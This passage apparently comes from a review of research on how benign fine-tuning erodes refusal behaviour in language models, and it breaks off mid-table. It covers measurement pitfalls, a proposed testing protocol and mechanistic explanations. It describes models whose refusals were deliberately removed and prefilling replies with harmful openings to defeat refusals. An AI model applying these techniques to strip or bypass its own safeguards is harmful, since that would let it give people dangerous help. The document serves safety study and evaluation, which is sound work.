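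A medical model could also appear safer because it has become worse at operating the robot. If it answers a harmful instruction with a garbled command, it may do no harm without having refused. The researchers also gave all 72 models a matching set of harmless instructions, but their comparison of the medical pairs covers only violations. Comparing how often UltraMedical and its originals completed the harmless tasks would help show whether the medical models had become less capable.

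The two studies have no pair in common, so their results don't contradict each other. Liu and colleagues compared two models from one developer with their originals, using conversations designed to wear down a refusal, while the robot study used single direct instructions. A clinic choosing a medical model would learn little from an average over all 16 pairs, because different model families can show opposite results.

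### Fine-tuned models on Hugging Face

Han and Takahashi (*Safety Direction Adapter*, 2026) studied models fine-tuned for a wider range of purposes, as groundwork for a method of repairing such models. In January 2026 they ranked the models of 1 to 2 billion weights on Hugging Face by how many people had built on them. They collected 2,688 fine-tuned versions of the four most popular and used keywords to narrow these to 1,298. A language model then checked how well each model card, the page that describes a model, documented the work. From the better-documented models, they picked a varied selection by hand, including some deliberately made unsafe.

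The researchers compared eight models with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and four with Qwen3-1.7B. They also added four versions each of an 8-billion-parameter Llama and a 27-billion-parameter Qwen. The selection was not random, and the researchers warn against treating its averages as rates for Hugging Face as a whole.

The safety score is 100 minus the average attack success rate on five public tests. The Llama models' average score fell 4.9 points, from 55.8 to 50.9, while the Qwen models' average rose slightly, from 64.0 to 64.7. By size, models with 8 billion weights gained an average of 1.4 points and those with 27 billion lost 2.3. These averages combine very different kinds of fine-tuning, so the table lists 16 of the 20 models by purpose. Its figures are in percentage points, and a negative figure is an improvement.

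| Purpose | Model and original | Safety loss | Rise in over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | code-instruct, Llama 1B | 3.1 | −12.6 |
| Programming | Sushi-Coder, Qwen 1.7B | 13.5 | 9.0 |
| Programming | LeetCoder, Llama 8B | 13.3 | −9.2 |
| Programming | CodeForged, Qwen 27B | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Using software tools | APIGen-FC, Llama 1B | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Using software tools | Instruct-v2-FC, Llama 1B | 5.7 | 1.7 |
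| Using software tools | Qwen3-1.7B-FC, Qwen 1.7B | −18.5 | 29.7 |
| Assessing cyber threats | CyberXP, Llama 1B | 2.0 | −10.3 |
| General instructions | Vikhr-Instruct, Llama 1B | −6.2 | 0.5 |
| Content safety | Aegis-SFT-DPO, Llama 1B | 14.2 | 0.8 |
| Content safety | DynaGuard, Qwen 1.7B | −0.5 | 23.0 |
| Content safety | Nemotron-Guard, Llama 8B | −11.9 | 9.2 |
| Removing refusals | Abliterated, Llama 1B | 1.9 | 2.0 |
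| Removing refusals | Uncensored, Llama 8B | −3.8 | −4.4 |
| Removing refusals | Abliterated, Qwen 27B | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Removing refusals | Jailbreak, Qwen 27B | 0.3 | 7.5 |

Qwen3-1.7B-FC improved the most in safety, but it became more reluctant to answer anything. It accepted only about 17% of harmless requests that sound dangerous, compared with 46% for the original. All four small Qwen models refused more harmless requests than their original did, by an average of 20 points. The Qwen family's steady safety score does not reflect this considerable loss of usefulness.

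The average loss of 4.9 points for the small Llama models is misleading. One of the eight is Llama-3.2-1B itself, which Meta released without the post-training that produced the Instruct version, and it scored 17.5 points lower for safety than Instruct. Two of the others, Aegis-SFT-DPO and code-instruct, probably started from Llama-3.2-1B. Han and Takahashi measured how far the weights in one middle layer of each model were from those of Instruct. The difference was 18.3% for all three of these models, but no more than 3.8% for the other five. It is very unlikely that two models fine-tuned from Instruct would both end up exactly as far from it as Llama-3.2-1B is.

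If the two models did start from the earlier version, fine-tuning raised their scores. The 14.2-point loss for Aegis-SFT-DPO becomes a gain of about 3 points over its likely starting point, and the 3.1-point loss for code-instruct becomes a gain of about 14. The four ordinary fine-tuned models that remain after excluding these two, as well as the earlier Llama version and the model whose maker removed its refusals, lost an average of only 0.6 points. The original figures don't measure the effect of fine-tuning, but they are still relevant to a company that downloads one of the fine-tuned models expecting it to refuse as often as Instruct does.

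Small differences in the table are also unreliable because the three judge models that labeled each reply often disagreed. In a check of about 276,000 replies from the repaired versions of the models in the table, all three labels matched only 22.4% of the time. Three labels chosen at random from two options would match 25% of the time. The labels for direct harmful requests seem more reliable. A fourth model labeled a sample of replies to HarmBench requests, and its labels matched the majority label 79% of the time.

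The models whose makers had tried to remove refusals are a useful check on the test, because they should show large losses in safety. The largest loss among them was 6.4 points, and the Uncensored model scored as safer than its original. Perhaps the removal had not worked well. Han and Takahashi also gave every model a system prompt telling it to refuse unsafe requests, which may have offset some of the effect of the fine-tuning.

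The losses of more than 13 points for Sushi-Coder and LeetCoder are harder to dismiss. The two models come from different original families, and their losses fit the controlled experiments, in which training on programming instructions also made models less safe. But both models also lost more than 12 points on tests of general knowledge and reasoning. A company that tested for general ability might have noticed this damage and trained more gently.

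### Models tuned to reason

Latif and colleagues compared the reasoning model VibeThinker-3B with the ordinary chat model Qwen2.5-3B, which they list as its original. They sent 200 harmful requests to each model eight times and used a judge model to check the full responses, including the reasoning, for harmful help. The judge model classified 10.5% of the original's responses and 15.4% of VibeThinker's as harmful. The requests came from two collections, and the rate rose on both, from 5.5% to 8.3% on AILuminate and from 14.6% to 22.6% on SORRY-Bench.

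The final Think version of the smaller Olmo 3 also gave unsafe answers more often than the final Instruct version, and the gap is unlikely to be due to chance on either collection. But neither is the original of the other, and they were trained on different data with different objectives, so Latif and colleagues don't attribute the difference to reasoning alone.

Unsafe rates changed little in the Olmo 3 model that was trained directly from the base model with rewards on mathematics. Its unsafe rate was 35.1% on SORRY-Bench, compared with 39.0% for the base model, and 39.2% on AILuminate, compared with 35.4%. This roughly fits the argument by Cho and colleagues, since training on equations does little to favour unsafe answers. However, the base model refused few requests to begin with, so training could not have removed many refusals.

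A reasoning model may also be less safe simply because it reasons before answering. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns reasoning on or off without changing any weights, and Latif and colleagues tested four sizes both ways.

| Qwen3 model | Unsafe answers, reasoning off | Unsafe answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 47.1% | 52.8% |
| 1.7B | 31.7% | 40.8% |
| 4B | 16.4% | 18.9% |
| 8B | 18.3% | 20.0% |

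The rate rose at every size, although the rise for the 8B model could be due to chance. When the researchers also counted harmful content in the reasoning, the rise was 5.2 to 13.4 points and was clear at all four sizes. Scores from a separate judge model, built by the makers of SORRY-Bench, also showed more compliance with reasoning on.

Switching on reasoning, without any retraining, can raise the rate of unsafe answers by about as much as the gap between VibeThinker and its original. Some of VibeThinker's apparent safety loss may therefore come from its lengthy reasoning rather than from a weaker ability to refuse. The comparison cannot separate the two explanations, because only VibeThinker reasons at length. The same problem could affect the II-Medical pairs if the original Qwen3 models answered with reasoning switched off.

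Latif and colleagues state that more reasoning raised the unsafe rate "in all cases", and their measured rates support this for the comparisons they chose. But reasoning models are not always less safe than ordinary ones. In the wider audit, VibeThinker gave unsafe answers less often than Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a chat model of similar size, on both AILuminate (18.3% against 21.8%) and SORRY-Bench (14.5% against 19.3%). VibeThinker's figures exclude the many requests for which it never reached an answer. For a company choosing between small models, which original a model was built from may matter as much as whether it was trained to reason.

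### What fine-tuners disclose

A company could avoid much of this testing if fine-tuners published before-and-after results, but few seem to. Of the 1,298 model cards that Han and Takahashi kept after their keyword search, 147 (11%) documented a safety-related aim or measure. Among the kept cards for versions of the 8-billion-weight Llama, the share was 14%. If none of the discarded cards documented such an aim or measure, the share across all 2,688 models is about 5%.

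The number of fine-tuners who report a safety test is even lower than these figures, because a card could count if it described a safety dataset without giving any results. The researchers' list of safety notes also includes cards announcing that the maker had removed the model's refusals. By comparison, 1,067 of the 1,298 cards described the model's intended task.

*A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) covers nearly 98,000 Hugging Face models, using a standard machine-readable record of what each one contains. Only 9,555 of the records (9.8%) had an entry in the field for a safety risk assessment. The field for intended use was empty in every record, even though many model cards describe one, so the automatic records miss some information and the true share of models with a safety assessment could be higher.

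*AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) reports a much higher figure. About 65% of the 100 model cards it examined included some form of safety evaluation, though often a superficial one. This sample is small and probably better documented than most, since over 90% of the cards also described the model's architecture and how its developers had evaluated it. Neither count separates fine-tuned models from originals, or shows whether a fine-tuner ran new safety tests or just copied the original's results into the new card.

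*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a separate safety card to deal with this. The card would apply to only one release, and anyone who fine-tuned the model would have to update or replace it with new evaluations. This would at least make it obvious when a fine-tuner had relied on someone else's results.

Companies that sell fine-tuned models tend to emphasise performance on the work their customers pay for. The abstract of the *Composer 2 Technical Report* focuses on coding and reports a score of 61.3 on Cursor's own benchmark. For Tenet, Fireworks AI highlights the gain on legal assignments and reports "no significant regression on legal knowledge benchmarks". That before-and-after check is useful, but a model can keep its legal knowledge and still stop refusing harmful requests. These summaries don't establish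 whether Cursor or Harvey tested for safety, since a company may run such tests without advertising them.

Thomson Reuters lists "adversarial safety studies" and human testing among the work that went into its Thomson models. To judge whether fine-tuning had weakened the models' safety, a customer would also need the original Qwen models' results on the same tests.

Outsiders seldom test closed commercial models against their originals, and the published comparisons mostly cover small models that anyone can download. An outsider could send the same harmful requests to Composer 2 through Cursor's editor and to a downloaded copy of its original, Kimi K2.5. But the editor may add its own instructions or filters, so any difference in refusals could be due to those rather than the fine-tuning.

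## How the choice of test changes the result

A tester who has both the original model and the fine-tuned one can still get very different figures for the safety loss. The figure depends on chance in training, how the models generate replies, which harmful requests the tester sends, and which judge model scores the replies.

### Variation between runs

Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, repeated each step of an ordinary experiment to see how much the results varied. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B with LoRA on samples of Dolly and Alpaca, each containing 14,624 pairs, with the safety-related examples removed. They trained each combination of model and dataset five times with different random seeds, saving a copy of the model after each of five passes through the data. They then sent the 440 SORRY-Bench requests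 to every copy, and the benchmark's own judge model classified each reply by whether it fulfilled the request.

The team generated replies at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most probable token, and at 0.7, where it sometimes picks a less probable one. In the most extreme case, Llama after four passes through Dolly fulfilled either 73% or 82% of the 440 requests depending on the seed, a difference of about 40 requests.

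Suppose a company tests a safety remedy by training one model without it and one with it. The remedy does nothing, but by chance the first model comes out at 82% and the second at 73%. The usual margin of error for 440 requests is about four points either way, so the two ranges (78% to 86% and 69% to 77%) would not overlap, and the company would conclude that the remedy works. That margin accounts for the choice of requests but not for chance differences between training runs. Those differences can be larger than in this example. Three Alpaca runs on Llama-3.1-8B were spread over 25 points.

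Temperature had a smaller effect. Llama's average harmfulness was always higher at 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges overlapped so much that a researcher with one run at each setting could have found the opposite. Mistral showed no clear difference. Asking the same model the same questions again also changed the score, generally by more for fine-tuned models than for the originals. One fine-tuned Llama rebuked a user who asked for abuse aimed at Asian students, then wrote the abuse on another attempt.

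Harmful replies increased with every seed, though by different amounts, and the increase was substantial in all four combinations of model and data. The reason for the increase is less clear, because Fraser and colleagues describe both models as instruction-tuned but link to the versions without that training. If they used those versions, there was little safety training to lose, and part of the increase may come from the models learning to answer questions. Harmful replies were much rarer when the team trained Llama on the same questions with answers Llama had written itself. The new answers therefore seem to matter more than the training process itself.

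The team got the opposite result with GPT-4o mini, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. After training on Alpaca, the model was safer on average than the original, though results again varied widely between seeds. They suspect that OpenAI added its own safeguards, and the training log recorded a safety check. One Alpaca run cost $17.42, so five cost about $87. Such costs, which are far higher for large models, help explain why researchers often report a single training run.

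### Training towards a stated goal

Researchers also choose how long and how hard to train, often without a clear reason, whereas a company trains until the model does its job well. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, argue that researchers should do the same. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models on tasks with checkable answers: school mathematics (GSM8K), science questions with reasoning (Science10k), multiple-choice school science (ARC) and true-or-false questions about a passage (BoolQ). For each task they tried four LoRA settings and up to five passes through the training data, then picked the most accurate version. The judge model Llama Guard 3 assessed replies to 1,840 harmful requests, and the table gives the percentage it labelled unsafe.

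| Original model | Before | GSM8K | Science10k | ARC | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 9.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 10.7 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.1 | 6.9 | 3.6 | 6.5 | 7.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 27.0 | 8.5 | 14.2 | 48.7 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8 | 7.0 | 5.7 | 35.8 | 7.1 |

The rate of harmful replies rose in 11 of the 16 cases, but in eight of those it rose by less than three points. Qwen3-4B, which started with a high rate, became much safer on three of the tasks. Harmful replies generally increased during the first pass or two of training and then declined while accuracy was still improving. Stopping after one pass would therefore have shown a larger loss of safety than a company would see in the version it sold. This somewhat supports the argument that poor training settings cause much of the loss. However, the tasks were narrow, and narrow tasks often did little damage in other experiments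 too.

### Incoherent replies

The two very high figures for ARC are probably due more to the judge, Llama Guard, than to the models. Training on ARC teaches a model to answer with a single letter, and the fine-tuned Qwen models often answered harmful requests the same way. Llama Guard labelled many of these replies unsafe. It also labelled the reply "FALSE" unsafe when a Llama model trained on BoolQ gave it to a user asking how to destroy the evidence of a murder. Vishnubhotla and colleagues think such exchanges were too unlike the judge's training data for its verdicts to be reliable.

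They found these cases by measuring perplexity, which is high when a text looks improbable to a language model. For a reply of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) Σ log P(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁))

where P is the probability that the measuring model, here the old GPT-2, gives to each token. Among the fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-4B, the harmfulness rate rose along with perplexity. A reader who saw only the harmfulness rate would have mistaken a model that could no longer hold a conversation for a dangerous one.

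Suppose the furniture retailer fine-tunes a second model to sort customers' messages with one-letter codes. A tester sends it 100 harmful requests. The model refuses 60, gives harmful help with 10, and answers the other 30 with a stray letter. The original model refused 95 and helped with 5, for an attack success rate of 5%.

| Incoherent replies count as | Calculation | Attack success rate | Safety loss |
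|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 40 of 100 | 40% | 35 points |
| Safe | 10 of 100 | 10% | 5 points |
| Set aside | 10 of 70 | 14.3% | 9.3 points |

The 10% figure describes these 100 replies best, because a stray letter helps nobody, but it doesn't show that the model now refuses 35 fewer requests. Leaving out the 30 assumes that the model would have handled those requests like the other 70 if it had answered properly, which nobody knows. It is safest to publish separate counts of refusals, helpful replies and replies that do neither. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026), a study of fine-tuned guard models, does this by putting the third group in an "ambiguous" category.

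The problem casts some doubt on the earlier finding by Guan and colleagues that training on very short answers badly weakens refusals, although they used a different judge. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest rewriting the safety test for models of this kind in the format of the model's task. The retailer could check which codes its sorting model gives to threatening or illegal messages. This would test something closer to the harm the model could do in use.

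### Judges and benchmarks that disagree

Different judges can also give conflicting scores to the same coherent replies. Vishnubhotla and colleagues fine-tuned the same four models on Alpaca, which teaches ordinary written answers, and scored the replies with two judges. Llama Guard checks whether a reply is harmful, while the SORRY-Bench judge checks whether it fulfils the request. Compliance rates were generally higher than harmfulness rates, because a model can comply without saying anything dangerous. For Llama-3.2-1B, harmfulness fell between the first and fifth training passes while compliance rose. This difference between judges may explain why Fraser and colleagues, who used the SORRY-Bench judge, never saw safety recover with longer training.

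Fraser and colleagues give an example of two replies that were both judged "fulfilled" but differed widely in toxicity. When a user asked for insults to use on a relative over dinner, the fine-tuned Mistral supplied a list, which a separate tool scored at 0.90 for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 1. The fine-tuned Llama made a vague remark about the economy, which scored 0.04. Both replies counted equally towards the harmfulness rate.

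The choice of requests can reverse a conclusion. After training on GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B was clearly safer than the original on SORRY-Bench but less safe on 500 plainly malicious requests from the BeaverTails collection. The language matters as well. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on the same 1,000 harmless examples in nine languages. Gemma-3-4B's compliance with harmful requests hardly changed when they trained and tested it in English, but rose to four times the original model's level when they did both in Portuguese.

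Results also vary with the instructions given to the judge. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Xinran Zhang (2026) had one judge model assess the same replies from six well-known models using 12 versions of the same instructions. Depending on the wording, the share of DeepSeek V3's replies judged harmful ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, while GPT-4.1's share moved by only 2.1 points. Disputes about copyright caused the largest swings.

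Keeping the same judge and wording for both models removes much of this variation, but only if the judge makes the same mistakes about both. Fine-tuning changes how a model writes, and judges are sensitive to style. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found that changing only the style of replies could raise the share of harmful ones a judge missed by up to 24 percentage points. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports that the same judge may also change its verdict when a reply is paraphrased or translated.

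### Direction, size and the ranking of remedies

The best check on whether the losses are real is to have people read the replies without knowing which model wrote them. In *Lost in Refusal*, Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham (2026) fine-tuned Tiny Aya Global, a multilingual model with 3.35 billion weights, on 1,800 harmless examples in English, Korean and Chinese. Their judge model flagged 5.2% of the original model's Korean replies to harmful requests and 17.9% of the fine-tuned model's, averaged over three seeds. It detected no change in English.

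Three native Korean speakers from outside the team then read replies from one of the seeds. All three found a rise, of 6.0, 9.6 and 10.4 percentage points, compared with the judge's 14.1. One of the researchers, who also read Korean replies, found no statistically clear rise. After fine-tuning, the share of Korean replies to harmless requests that the judge flagged also rose by 5.5 points, so it was probably reacting in part to the new style. Most of the readings therefore confirmed the harm, but the judge overstated it. The readings cover only one language and one judge, so they can't be used to correct the figures for Alpaca or Dolly.

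Harmless fine-tuning tends to make models less safe. Several teams using different judges have found this effect, and human readers have confirmed it in one case. Some models in these studies became safer, though a few of those gains are doubtful. For example, Qwen3-0.6B complied with fewer harmful requests after fine-tuning, but Hawkins and colleagues found that it also complied with fewer harmless ones and suspect that the model was breaking down.

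No single figure gives the size of the safety loss, because each published percentage describes one model, one way of training it and one test. When Hawkins and colleagues changed only the constant that scales the LoRA add-on, Gemma-3-1B's compliance after English training rose from 44.1% to 65.5%. The original model's compliance was 30.2%, so both settings show a loss, but the larger loss is about two and a half times the smaller.

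Rankings of remedies are the least reliable results, because remedies often differ less from each other than runs do. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) compares two treatments that developers can apply before release to make a model resist harmful fine-tuning. With the first seed, the harmful rate after such fine-tuning was 15.7% for the older treatment, RepNoise, and 27.5% for the new one, BECON. With the next two seeds, RepNoise's rate was 44.4% and 36.9%, while BECON's was about 24.6% both times, so testing only the first seed would have favored the wrong treatment.

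The choice of model matters too. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested SafeLoRA, which adjusts a LoRA add-on after training to protect the original model's safety. On GSM8K, it made Qwen3-4B both safer and more accurate. On Science10k, the SafeLoRA versions of Qwen3-8B that they selected were both less safe and less accurate than the version with ordinary LoRA. A judge may also favour a remedy that teaches a model to refuse in stock phrases. Nikkumbh and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason for one remedy's advantage in their own results. Large gaps are more trustworthy than small ones, since in Zhang's experiment the safest and least safe of the six models kept their ranks under nearly every wording, while those in the middle often swapped.

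### What a sound test would contain

A company that has fine-tuned a model should test both the original and the exact version it intends to release. It should send both models the same requests, with the same system prompt and the temperature that the product will use. If the temperature is above zero, it should send each request to each model several times. A researcher who wants to judge a method has to train with several seeds, but a company releases one model and can test that one. The company has to repeat the test whenever it retrains, even on the same training file.

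The test requests should come from at least two collections and cover every language customers will write in. *SafeTune* (2026), a software library for checking and repairing fine-tuned models, uses several benchmarks because a single one is an unreliable summary. The test should also include harmless requests, to measure over-refusal and to check whether the judge now raises more false alarms. The report should give the judge's name and exact instructions, and count refusals, harmful help and incoherent replies separately.

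The test should compare the two models' replies to each request. Suppose that, of 440 requests, 20 get a safe reply from the original model and a harmful one from the fine-tuned model, and eight go the other way. The rate of harmful replies rises by only 2.7 percentage points. If fine-tuning had made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time, so the rise deserves attention even though it is small.

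The computing is cheap. One round of testing by Nikkumbh and colleagues used 2,463 requests, 935,000 input tokens and 473,000 output tokens. At the launch prices of Cursor's Composer 2, that would cost about $1.65, or $16.50 for five rounds on each of two models, plus the cost of the judge. Somebody who speaks the language should also read a sample of replies without knowing which model wrote them. Reading replies to 150 requests from each of two models would take five hours at a minute per reply.

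## Why a small amount of training can undo refusals

Refusals can weaken within the first few training updates. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to summarise harmless chat conversations. Its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.1% in ten updates, and was only 25.5% after the full run of more than 600. When they trained the model to write database queries instead, the rate was 13.6% after ten updates and 14.9% at the end.

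Researchers disagree about the cause. Some point to safety training's effect on the opening words of a reply, or to the small number of weights that refusal depends on. Others blame the new training data, the much larger scale of pretraining, or careless training settings.

### The opening words of a reply

Qi and colleagues argue that safety training takes a shortcut. During pretraining, a model learns from ordinary text that a reply beginning "I cannot" seldom goes on to help. Safety training therefore only has to make such openings likely after a harmful request, and it can leave the rest of the model's behaviour almost unchanged.

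The team tested this on base models. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the 330 requests from the 2023 study. The rate fell to 16.4% when the researchers started each reply with "I cannot", and to 2.1% with "I apologize, but I cannot". For the base version of Gemma-7B, the same openings cut the rate from 85.4% to 8.7% and 1.0%, respectively.

Changing the opening words can also make a model less safe. The safety-trained Llama-2 gave no harmful answers in the first of these tests, but when its reply already began with five tokens of a harmful answer, it continued harmfully 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

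To see where in a reply safety training had changed the model, the researchers calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence at each position:

D = Σ P(v) log [P(v) / Q(v)]

The sum runs over every token v that could come next. P is its probability in the safety-trained model and Q its probability in the base model. Suppose only two continuations are possible, a refusal and an answer. If the safety-trained model gives the refusal a probability of 99% and the base model gives it 10%, the divergence is about 2.2. With probabilities of 60% and 50%, it is 0.02. On a set of harmful answers, the divergence for both Llama-2 and Gemma was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones.

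Ordinary safety training gives a model little reason to learn to refuse beyond the first few words of a reply. Nobody writes an example answer that starts explaining how to build a bomb and then refuses. And once a model reliably opens with a refusal, it produces almost no harmful openings for preference training to penalise. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues, in *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through the Lens of Incomplete Safety Learning*, also report that safety training changes early positions in a reply most and later ones very little. Other kinds of safety training can change later positions more. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026) describes a model, trained to reason about safety, whose divergence from its base model stayed high throughout its replies to safety prompts. But divergence measures only the size of a change, so high divergence does not by itself mean a safer model.

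Harmless data could weaken refusals because chat models also open helpful replies with set phrases, such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!" The furniture retailer's staff would go straight to the delivery date, so training on their replies has to overcome the model's confidence in its usual opening. Qi and colleagues found that the first few tokens did push the weights hardest, and they suggest that these pushes also disturb the openings of refusals.

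If this is right, a model whose refusals reach deeper into the reply should lose less of its safety training. The team gave Llama-2 extra training on refusals that begin partway through a harmful answer, then fine-tuned it on the chat summaries. Its attack success rate was then 2.1%, compared with an average of 23.4% for the ordinary model. But the extra training also gave the model more refusals to learn from, so depth may not explain the whole improvement.

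### A few weights or directions

Refusal may also be fragile because it depends on a small part of the model, which training can disturb without much harm to the rest. A model's internal state at each token is a list of several thousand numbers. A direction is a fixed weighting of those numbers, and the weighted sum gives the state's position along it. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* cites work by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that traced refusal to a single direction. Later researchers found several related directions, or traced safety behaviour to particular layers, neurons and attention heads. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* reports that three common methods of safety training only minimally change the weights of the MLP layers, which process each position in the text separately.

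An experiment suggests that refusals are easier to disrupt than other abilities, whatever the training data contain. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) added increasing amounts of random noise to a model's weights. At one noise level, the refusals had disappeared while the model's score for ordinary conversation was still declining slowly.

Researchers call the region of weight settings in which refusals hold a "safety basin". Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*, tracked Qwen3-8B across such a region as it trained on 5,000 Dolly examples. They measured how far its weights had moved towards those of a copy trained to be harmful. As this distance grew from zero to about 6 units, the model's safety score fell only from about 5 to 4. The weights then moved more slowly, but the score dropped below 1.

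This late collapse differs from the sudden early loss in Llama-2. LoRA may explain part of the difference, because its add-on starts at zero and could take longer to move a model to the edge of the basin. The safety basin account predicts that the damage depends mainly on how far training moves a few sensitive combinations of weights. Two datasets on unrelated subjects should then do equal harm if training on them moves those combinations equally far.

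### Resemblance to the safety data

Hsiung, Pang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* that safety training on a narrow range of text produces refusals that fit that range too closely. They say further training on text similar to the safety data then breaks those refusals more easily than training on different text.

Developers seldom publish their safety data, so the team did its own safety training. It taught the base version of Llama-2-7B to hold conversations and to refuse, using up to 7,774 harmful prompts paired with replies from Meta's safety-trained version. For each later training task, it ranked these safety examples by how similar the model's internal states were for the example and for the task. It then safety-trained separate models on the most similar examples, the least similar, or a random selection. The table gives the percentage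 of harmful replies after fine-tuning on harmless data, either Alpaca or chat summaries.

| Safety examples used | After Alpaca | After chat summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.3 | 55.7 |
| 1,000 most similar | 48.3 | 55.0 |
| 1,000 at random | 56.3 | 48.7 |
| 1,000 least similar | 45.3 | 47.7 |
| 5,000 most similar | 44.7 | 39.0 |
| 5,000 at random | 41.3 | 36.7 |
| 5,000 least similar | 39.7 | 35.7 |
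| All 7,774 | 32.3 | 29.7 |

The least similar examples gave better results than the most similar ones in all four comparisons, but only by three to seven points. Differences this small could come from chance in training, and 1,000 random examples did worse on Alpaca than either selected set. The largest advantage that Hsiung and colleagues report, 10.33 points, comes from a trial in which they also mixed safety examples into the Alpaca data. The amount of safety data mattered more than its similarity, since using all the examples instead of 1,000 lowered the rate by 13 to 25 points.

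ORCA, another collection of general instructions, is a counterexample. Kim and colleagues trained Llama-2 on 15,000 ORCA examples and measured an attack success rate of zero, compared with 16.0% after Dolly and 18.5% after Alpaca. ORCA was the most similar of the three to a public safety dataset, so the similarity account predicts that it would do the most damage. But all three similarity scores were close to zero, so the ranking may mean little.

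Another explanation based on the training data is that some harmless examples pull the weights against safety training. Two teams, He and colleagues and Guan and colleagues, used related ideas to find the examples that did the most damage in their experiments. If this conflict were the main cause, examples with very little of it should leave refusals nearly intact. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, tested this by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 100 Alpaca examples at a time. Random examples raised the attack success rate to 76.2%. The examples with the least conflict raised it to 52.7% by one team's ranking and 66.7% by the other's. Choosing examples carefully therefore reduces the loss of refusals, sometimes considerably, but a large loss does not require conflict.

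### Falling back towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) attributes the loss of safety training to the much larger size of the pretraining data. It treats a language model as a way of compressing text, because the better a model predicts a text, the less space is needed to store it. Further training changes how well the model compresses each earlier dataset, in inverse proportion to the dataset's size. If the pretraining data is 10,000 times as large as the safety data, compression of the safety data changes 10,000 times as much. The model therefore tends to keep what it learned in pretraining and lose what it learned afterwards. The paper calls this tendency elasticity.

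The paper found that elasticity grew with model size and the amount of pretraining data, so larger models should lose more of their refusals. In the closest available comparison, however, the larger model lost fewer. In *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, training on general or programming instructions raised Qwen3-8B's compliance with harmful requests from 3.1% to between 23.3% and 33.7%, and Qwen3-32B's from 2.1% to between 13.2% and 21.9%. Both received the same LoRA training, which may disturb a larger model less, so this is not a clean test of the effect of size.

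Elasticity also doesn't clearly explain why fine-tuning on mathematics problems often leaves refusals intact when fine-tuning on Alpaca does not. And if a model were simply returning to its earlier state, its weights would move back along the line from the safety-trained weights to the unaligned ones. But *AsFT*, which proposes a safer fine-tuning method, reports that movement along this line preserves safety, while movement at right angles to it quickly degrades safety. The theory also assumes a particular distribution of probability over text, and its proponents acknowledge that they have not tested it systematically across the whole of pretraining and safety training. Elasticity remains plausible as a background condition, but there is little direct evidence for it from commercial kinds of fine-tuning.

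### A broken link between recognition and refusal

Guo and colleagues propose that a model learns to recognise harmful content during pretraining, and that safety training then connects that recognition to refusal. In their view, harmless fine-tuning disrupts this connection close to the model's output but leaves the recognition intact.

They looked for this route with Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive a model's answer is to its weights. Suppose someone nudges one weight slightly while the model considers a harmful request. If the probability of a refusal hardly changes, the Fisher information for that weight is low, and if the probability jumps, it is high. Weights also act together, so for each block of weights the team calculated

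F = (1/N) Σ gᵢgᵢᵀ

where N is the number of examples and gᵢ lists how strongly each weight affects the log-probability of the correct reply to example i. The largest eigenvalue of F, written λ, gives the sensitivity to the most damaging combination of nudges, which the researchers call sharpness. A small step of length a in that direction changes the model's refusal behaviour by about ½λa². If a few combinations account for most of the sensitivity, F is effectively low-rank.

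The team compared 100 harmful requests, each paired with a refusal, with 100 science questions. Before any extra training, the most sensitive combination in each block accounted for 49% of the measured sensitivity for refusals and 27% for science. In one of the last layers, the figures were 72% and 22%. The difference was smaller by another measure, with about eight important combinations for refusals and 11 for science.

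The researchers then gave the model extra safety training, which lowered its sharpness for refusals about a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples lowered it further in the middle layers but raised it 11.2-fold in the final layer, where sharpness for science rose only 1.2-fold. By the formula above, the same small step in the worst direction would now change refusals 11.2 times as much.

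This rise in sharpness may be partly a result of the loss of refusals, rather than a cause of it. The entries in gᵢ tend to grow when the correct reply becomes unlikely, so a model that has stopped refusing would show higher sharpness for refusals whatever made it stop.

The next table gives the attack success rate, in percent, of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct before and after training on Alpaca. The researchers tested the model as Meta released it and with two amounts of extra safety training.

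| Starting model | Before | 100 examples, all weights | 100 examples, LoRA | 5,000 examples, all weights | 5,000 examples, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 6.2 | 75.4 | 2.4 | 71.2 | 44.8 |
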